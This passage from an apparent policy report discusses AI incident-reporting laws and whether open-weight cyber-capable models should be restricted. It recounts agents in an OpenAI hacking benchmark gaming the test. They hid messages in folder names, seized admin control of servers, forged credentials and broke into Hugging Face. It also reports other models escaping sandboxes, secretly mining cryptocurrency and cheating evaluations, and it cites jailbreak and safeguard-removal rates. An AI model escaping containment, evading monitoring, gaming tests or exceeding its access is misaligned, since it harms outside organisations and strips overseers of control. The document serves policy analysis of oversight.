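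Confiding in the NSA is also uncomfortable because the agency both protects American secrets and reads other countries', and a weakness in common cryptography could help it spy. An agency can also store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a way in, and no later upgrade will protect those copies. So far, the NSA has publicly urged people to abandon the vulnerable systems, which is evidence against the suspicion that it wants to exploit the weaknesses quietly. Britain's NCSC, which the Americans briefed, has confirmed that the discovery is real, but most other governments have to rely on these statements without being able to check them.

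Secrecy may not last long either. The companies warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but if they did, two teams found them within months of each other, and a third could too.

A law for such cases could let a finder keep the method secret but set a date for naming the affected algorithms. It could also require the finder to tell an international group of cryptographers as well as its own government. The date would be hard to choose. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to be safe by mid-2027 from the weaknesses they found, so naming the algorithms then would do them little harm, but it could still do great harm to everyone who has not finished switching.

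## Duties to report incidents caused by AI models

An AI incident report describes harm or danger caused by a model's behaviour, or by someone stealing or tampering with the model, so that officials and other developers can prevent a repeat. It differs from a software vulnerability report, which identifies a flaw for the software's maker to fix.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to both kinds of report and an ordinary breach notice. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw in its product that OpenAI's agents had exploited. JFrog could fix the flaw without knowing what the agents were doing. On 16 July, Hugging Face published the breach notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), announcing that an intruder had reached some internal data and credentials and advising users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible.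 Only OpenAI could explain what its models had been doing and why, and it began to do so on 21 July.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never planned to release. Both models had reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. The test machines had no direct internet access.

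According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. The agents were trying to cheat and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

The full technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that the trouble had begun two months earlier:

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed |
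|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for each other on a shared server and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool. Staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared server, which they already controlled as administrators | Monitoring systems. OpenAI took the server offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
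| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, partly with users' credentials that they had found online | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research machines | A monitoring tool, which led OpenAI to investigate |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. A GPT-5.6 agent also copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

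Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during its internal investigation and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

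OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour, and they published their own report in August. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Other companies have described similar behaviour. Alibaba researchers reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall alarm alerted them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version to try to escape from a closed environment. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Neither case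 is known to have hurt anyone, and most reporting laws handle such near misses badly.

### What the laws count as an incident

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
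2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. As in the FRONTIER Act, this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during a test designed to bring out such deception.

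The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same four categories. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the California and New York definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same list but removes the words about death and injury from the first and third categories. Any theft of a frontier model's weights would therefore be reportable, as would any "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

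In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the reporting deadlines. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, although the Act's definition does not mention such breaches.

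| Rule | What a developer must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four kinds of incident above | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California and New York | Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | In force; the Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026 |
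| FRONTIER Act | The four kinds, but weight theft and loss of control count without any injury | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, resistance to shutdown, concealment from monitoring, or loss of control; only outside structured testing | Bill |

The laws also differ in how quickly a developer must report and what officials may do with the report:

| Rule | Normal deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Largest penalty |
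|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
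| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Commerce Department | Confidential | $1 million per violation per day |

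The Illinois Senate Democrats say their state's law normally gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. In California and New York, and under the FRONTIER Act, the limit falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must send that report to the police or another suitable authority.

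In California and New York, every developer of a frontier model has to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. A start-up that trained a powerful model with investors' money could ignore the duty without facing this penalty.

### Was the July attack reportable?

It is unclear whether California's law, the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, required the incident to be reported. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third categories, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, so only the deception category could apply.

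The agents hid messages in folder names and forged administrator credentials, which could reasonably be called deceptive. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking, not to see whether models would evade its own controls. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot", which makes it hard to argue that the incident showed no increase in risk.

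But OpenAI could answer that the agents were taking shortcuts, not trying to mislead anyone. Forging a credential fools a computer, while the law covers deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer". A lawyer could defend either reading, and no court has interpreted the clause.

The EU's code covers the attack more clearly, since a break-in at another company is a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense. But the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and OpenAI probably had to report the incident if it was already selling that model in the EU. However, the Commission could not yet fine model developers in July.

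Of the American proposals, the FRONTIER Act would most clearly have required OpenAI to report the incident. The models left the environment OpenAI had built to contain them and attacked outside systems for days before the company knew, which is a loss of control on any ordinary reading. The bill would have required a report whether or not anyone was hurt.

The AI Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing could have excused OpenAI from reporting its models' attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's sponsors cited the attack as an example of the danger, although their draft dates from 13 July, before either company had announced anything.

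The deadline for a report would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. It connected its models to Hugging Face on 20 July, but it already knew on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal server.

| Rule | Covered? | Due if discovered on 20 July | Due if discovered on 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Perhaps, as deception | 4 August | 20 July |
| New York and Illinois laws, had they been in force | Perhaps, as deception | 23 July | 8 July |
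| EU code of practice | Probably, if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market | 25 July | 10 July |
| FRONTIER Act, had it been law | Yes, on an ordinary reading | 23 July | 8 July |

The earlier date matters because the agents did not find the Hugging Face credentials until 10 July. Although a report due on 8 July would not have stopped them by itself, it would have required someone at OpenAI to write down what the agents had done, and an official could have asked why the tests had resumed the day before.

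If OpenAI did file a report in California, the public cannot see it. CalMatters (2025) reports that officials will share such reports with the governor and legislators, possibly after redacting anything the company calls a trade secret. The state's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it will not name companies.

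### What the definitions miss

Laws that require a report only after someone is harmed are badly suited to models that find zero-days. Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of such a model from a California developer. The developer cannot cut off the group's access, so software makers and hospitals need a warning immediately. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to file an incident report until the theft results in death or injury, or until a catastrophe follows. By then the thieves may have had months to use the model. The FRONTIER Act and the EU code would both require a report of the theft itself.

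Even the FRONTIER Act does not cover unauthorised use of a model that stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in April, but there is no public sign that they reached its weights. The American definitions also exclude ordinary misuse. A developer that catches a criminal using its model to write a zero-day exploit does not have to report it unless the harm is enormous. Yet officials would probably learn more about the current threat from a few dozen such cases than from one catastrophe.

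Rules that apply only to models on sale miss accidents that happen before release. Some of the worst are likely to happen then, because developers test their strongest models before release, often with safeguards switched off. California's law handles this better than the EU's because it covers a frontier model from the start of training and requires incident reports to state whether internal use was involved. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI might have had to mention the July attack in that summary even if it was not a critical safety incident.

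Removing the injury requirement could make the reporting duty too broad. OpenAI found that, during one training run, its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. If each attempt counted as a loss of control, a developer could owe the government thousands of reports, most of them about minor events such as a model looking in the wrong folder.

A better rule would name events that staff can recognise without judging how dangerous they are. It could require a developer to report when a model enters another organisation's systems without permission or gains administrator control over the developer's own systems. The July attack meets the first test, and the server compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July meets the second.

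### Is a duty to report worth having?

One argument for requiring incident reports is that companies can learn from each other's mistakes. Several companies run tests like ExploitGym and could make the same mistakes as OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives pressed OpenAI hard to share what it had learned. OpenAI then published a long technical account and the changes it was making, so others could benefit without another attack.

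California's legislators also wanted early warning, and wrote in their law's findings that prompt reports let the government respond if dangerous abilities emerge in new models. If an agency had heard in June that agents had escaped from test environments at two companies, it could have warned a third company.

OpenAI published all this without any clear duty to do so, but it had little chance of keeping the matter quiet once it knew, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was working with the police. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server on 5 July is a better test of whether the law is needed, because no outsider was involved. The public heard about it only after the later attack led OpenAI to investigate. Other developers may have had similar accidents that never reached anyone else's systems, and we would not know about them without a duty to report.

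#### Liability

A company may hesitate to describe its own mistakes to a government that can fine it, and its lawyers will worry that a victim could use the report in court. New York's law partly addresses these concerns. It gives private people no right to sue over violations of the Act and preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. But neither New York nor California promises that a company will escape punishment for what it reports, which gives companies a reason to read vague terms such as "deceptive techniques" narrowly.

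Aviation offers one solution. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation workers, removes their names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator normally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within 10 days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

Pilots' anonymous reporting system would be harder to copy for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed report would often identify the company. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so their reports can stay anonymous. The rule about penalties would be easier to copy. A law could spare developers that promptly report a near miss, while still fining those that fail to report and letting victims sue when a developer's model harms them.

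#### Underreporting

Developers may also fail to report because nobody in charge understands what happened. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant this was. A fine would not have helped much, since people cannot report what they have not understood. Clear reporting triggers would help more. For example, if developers had to report any model that made itself an administrator, an engineer who discovered this could report it without understanding the rest of the incident.

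If a developer deliberately does not report an incident, others can still alert the authorities under California's law. Members of the public can report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could presumably do so once it knew which model had attacked it. Employees who manage safety risks can tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Illinois will also require independent audits, which might reveal incidents that a company did not report.

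#### Leaks

Criminals could use a collection of incident reports to learn how to make models misbehave or which developer has weak security. But the reports need not contain much, and those required by California and New York would give criminals little help. They include the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

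Other developers would not learn much from the short report either. The technical detail that would help them would also make a leak dangerous, so it makes sense to report it separately. The developer could send the government the short report within days, then share the methods with security staff at other companies once the makers of the affected software have released fixes. OpenAI did something close to this when it told JFrog about the flaws first and published its technical report in August. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that by late July, JFrog's release notes already credited OpenAI with finding eight of the flaws.

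#### Duplicate filings

From January, a large developer could have to report one incident to California, New York, two Illinois agencies and the EU, with at least three different deadlines. During an attack, the people writing these reports may also be the ones trying to stop the attack.

The three states use nearly the same definition, so a developer could send them nearly the same text, which reduces the burden of reporting to several agencies. California and New York would let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead if state officials judged it at least as strict. New York would want a copy of each federal report. These clauses have no effect yet because no such federal rule exists.

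Congress could create a federal reporting duty. Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would go further and replace the states' incident-reporting duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. State attorneys general could still ask to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that failed to file them.

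Replacing the state definitions with the federal one would be a good exchange for near misses, because the federal definition is broader. But that depends on the final wording. If Congress overrode the states and then restored the requirement of death or injury to satisfy the industry, a developer whose models broke into another company could again argue that it had nothing to report, and no state could pass a stricter rule.

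## Whether open-weight models should be restricted

Incident reports, suspension orders and vetted access all depend on the developer being able to see or stop what its model does. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that ability, so governments have to decide whether to allow developers to publish the weights of models that find zero-days.

*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes the main public dispute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

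### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists five differences between open-weight and closed models, drawn from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. More people can use an open-weight model, they can adapt it more freely, and they can run it on their own machines. The developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use. Many of the benefits and dangers come from the same features. For example, running a model locally lets a hospital search its own software for vulnerabilities without sending anything to an AI company, but it gives criminals the same privacy.

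Publishing weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims about a model, and some safety research needs direct access to the weights, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote the framework for the consultancy Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

Open-weight models differ from open-source software, which comes with code that anyone may read, change and pass on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that developers often call a model open while keeping its training data and much of its code private. Users can run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also attached a restrictive licence to the weights of its Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

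The weights matter most for misuse, because a criminal can use a model to attack a company without knowing how the developer trained it. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds them can still release them later. If someone discovers a dangerous new use after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one.

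### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Closed models give defenders a head start only until an open model catches up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured this lag for two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI tested each model, looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the time between their release dates.

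The tests included 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws, exploiting them and working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight required an expert with more than ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Each model tried that attack ten times.

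| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Closest closed model on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

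The open models were cheaper too. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can make do with DeepSeek, the weakest of these models, gets about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus.

Two models are a small sample, and AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. A bigger limitation is that all the closed models that the open ones matched came out before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in ability. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

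Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On this test, at least, the lag between closed and open-weight models did not grow. But a single benchmark can overstate a model's ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing firm Irregular found that the model succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation.

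Results on real software suggest a longer lag. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models took about 10 months to match the first system that could find flaws unaided with mostly correct results, and almost 14 months to match the first to do so with expert accuracy. These figures depend on publication dates, so an open model may have had the ability earlier.

### What Kimi K3 can find

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Chaos Labs' *Open Model Offensive Cyber* describes how the security researcher Chaofan Shou had 32 copies of K3 work in parallel on Redis, a widely used database. In less than two hours they found several vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them. Shou published exploits for four versions of Redis, including the latest.

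Chaos Labs calls this the first time a model behind the frontier found zero-days in current critical software, but Lbath and colleagues describe an earlier case. In April, Google's Chrome team confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5.

Shou's result came while Moonshot still controlled all access to K3, so a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented it, though better safeguards on Moonshot's own service might have.

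K3 looked less capable in government tests. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs website code. It never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they chose, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 was strong on well-defined tasks but did not get as far as a proven attack in open-ended research on real targets.

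These findings are compatible with Shou's, because V8 is among the most carefully defended software in the world and many products are easier targets. A model well behind the frontier can still find zero-days in programs that millions of people depend on.

### The argument for restriction

The case for stopping a developer from publishing a model's weights needs five premises:

1. The model gives attackers substantial ability that they do not already have.
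2. Its safeguards will not hold once people can download it.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. A restriction would keep the ability from attackers.
5. Defenders would lose less from the restriction than they gain.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

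The second term is never zero, because attackers already have other models, older hacking tools and skilled people. A model that can write an exploit therefore adds little risk if attackers can easily get the same exploit elsewhere. Zhang notes that people often struggle to agree on a baseline for this comparison. Kimi K3 shows how much the baseline matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before K3 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
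|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attacker can run any code in V8 | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

K3 gave attackers a real improvement over GLM-5.2, but its only advantages over the best closed models were privacy, permanent access and perhaps a lower price. The right comparison depends on whether attackers can get closed models to help them. If the safeguards on closed models work, K3 should be compared with the best model that attackers could already download.

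A regulator that compares each release only with the one before it could approve every release and still end up allowing a level of danger it would have rejected at the start. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared within about ten weeks, and each developer could have said that its model was only somewhat better than the last. In that time, open-weight models went from roughly the level of Opus 4.6 to nearly matching Mythos Preview on one exploit test.

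### Safeguards after download

The evidence for the second premise is strong. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop UK AISI and CAISI from using it for exploit work, and AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

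Someone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an AISI finding that this takes a few dozen examples and a few minutes. Filters and monitoring are even easier to avoid. Z.ai told Reuters (Baptista and Chen) that it had added systems to screen requests and monitor what GLM-5.3 does, but a person running a private copy can leave them out.

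Gomes's best objection is that closed models have the same weakness. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own customisation service, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. Criminals also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

This lowers the marginal risk of open models, but hosted models are still easier to control. A company that hosts a model can inspect training examples, close accounts and fix weaknesses. In June, for example, Anthropic added a filter against the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, which nobody could have done for a copy on a criminal's server.

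### Filtering the training data

If people can remove safeguards, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning to attack. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, K3.

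The removal reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test. By either measure, K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3.

Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the material Moonshot removed. It most likely came from general training in programming and reasoning, which also produced Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The filter may also have missed some relevant material, and Moonshot's result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

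The result is weaker evidence about filtering from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also says that the two models share a base. K3.1 Pro therefore still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking from that text. A developer that removed the hacking material from the text before training a model on it might get a bigger reduction.

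Filtering has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse. Refusal training leaves the ability in the model, whereas someone who wants a skill the model never learned must teach it, which takes data and computing power. But this helps only if the missing skill matters to an attacker, who could still use the abilities K3.1 Pro retains after its 9.5-point loss.

Filtering could also hurt defenders, who need working exploits to prove that a flaw is real. It seems to do little harm to ordinary programming. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot's experiment supports filtering as an extra precaution, but it gives no reason to treat a filtered model as safe to publish.

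### What irreversibility justifies

The third premise is true, since no court or company can recall every copy of a file. It supports waiting when the danger is uncertain, because a developer can still publish a model after waiting a month but cannot withdraw it once it is published. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set lower thresholds for concern before release than developers of closed models.

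The danger from a particular set of weights can still shrink as software makers fix the flaws the model can find and defenders get better tools. The harm is likely to be greatest in the first months after release, which suggests a delay rather than a permanent ban.

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted partners had access, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. But two weeks gives software makers little time to repair flaws. If they fix 1% of the remaining known flaws each day, the illustrative rate used earlier, they will have fixed about 13% when the weights are published.

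Özcan and colleagues propose a more general version of this approach, in which developers widen access to a model in stages as evidence of its safety grows. A dangerous model might be limited to vetted users for months, while a weak one could be public from the first day.

### Would attackers go without?

The fourth premise is the weakest. The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, so attackers could still use GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek if the United States or Europe banned publishing weights. Lawfare says it is too late to keep these abilities from malicious users, and that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has reached the same view.

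Gomes argues that restrictions could make matters worse by pushing users towards foreign providers and unsupervised copies. The evidence is indirect and includes the smuggling of restricted chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Neither shows what criminals would do if the next powerful model stayed closed, and some would use an older model with less success.

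Hardware also keeps some attackers out. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Others can rent the machines, but the rental firm may notice what they are doing.

Attackers use open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. But more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, takes this as evidence against a ban.

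A month is a short time. Investigators also often can't tell which model an attacker used, because a private copy sends no logs to the developer. But wider data gives Lambert's view some support. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack had not noticeably changed by autumn 2026. The strongest evidence for restriction still comes from tests of what models can do, with very little from harm traced to published weights.

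A restriction would work better if Chinese developers followed it too. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filtering suggest that the two companies take the risk seriously, but both still published their weights.

### What defenders would lose

Restricting open weights might have left Hugging Face without GLM-5.2, the model it used to investigate the July attack. Defenders also use open-weight models to look for flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a project in which 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports on a working codebase proved true.

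Restrictions could hurt poorer countries more than rich ones. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. In other countries, a ministry that cannot send its data abroad may have no choice but to download a model. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is the danger of concentrated power, because without them a few companies would control who may use the technology.

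However, open access does not help attackers and defenders equally. Zhang observes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to deal with every weakness.

The broader the restriction, the more defenders lose. A limit on all open-weight models would be very hard to justify, since most have little hacking ability. If only the few strongest stayed closed, defenders could keep using every earlier model, but they would need quick access to a closed model that does not refuse security work. Hugging Face did not have such access in July.

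### Why a narrower gap changes the answer

The longer open models lag behind closed ones, the more flaws defenders can find and repair with closed models before attackers get the same ability. At the 1% repair rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months leaves 16% to 5% of the known flaws unrepaired when an open model catches up. The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in July leaves 30% to 12%, about twice as many.

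This calculation assumes that defenders start searching as soon as the closed model appears, but it still shows why a release that was reasonable in 2025 might not be in 2026. An open model that reached the frontier first would give defenders no head start, and open models have already caught up with closed ones on some tests. According to Z.ai figures reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

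When the gap is narrow, several developers also tend to be close together, so stopping one of them achieves less. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, keeping K3.1 Pro closed would have denied attackers only what it could do better than GLM-5.3.

The gap may depend partly on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain K3's poor exploit results. Fable's safeguards block exploit work, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about exploits. If that is right, companies can lengthen the defenders' head start by preventing others from training on their models' answers, without limits on publishing weights.

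The evidence supports delaying the release of an open-weight model that is clearly better at attacks than anything people can already download, provided that defenders get access during the delay. It does not support a general ban. Regulators would have to compare each new model with what is already available and with what was available on a fixed earlier date, so that they notice when small improvements add up to a large one.

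## Legal means of limiting the spread of open-weight models

To delay an open-weight model or keep it out of certain places, a government can regulate the developer that publishes the weights, the company that distributes them, the business that uses the model, or the supplier of the computing power used to train it. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American law has little power over developers, so in 2026 the US government focused on American users and on chips.

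### Publishers and American export law

US export controls barely affect a developer that publishes its weights. Under the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified software counts as "published" once its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on a public website. The regulations don't cover published software, so nobody needs a licence to send it abroad. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese legal scholars think uploading weights to Hugging Face meets this definition.

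The exclusion makes sense for textbooks and research papers, because a licence cannot keep information secret when foreigners can already read it in a library. It works badly for dangerous models. The June order required a licence before foreigners could use Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers. On the usual reading of the rules, Anthropic would not have needed a licence to publish the model's weights to the world, which would have been far riskier.

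BIS, the bureau that runs the controls, could narrow the exclusion. It has done so for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Weights resemble the gun files in that a machine can use them immediately. But Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech.

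The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept the exclusion for published weights. It added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, with exemptions for some companies from allied countries. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because people abroad could already download the better model. Each stronger open release, including any from China, would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that the rule controlled.

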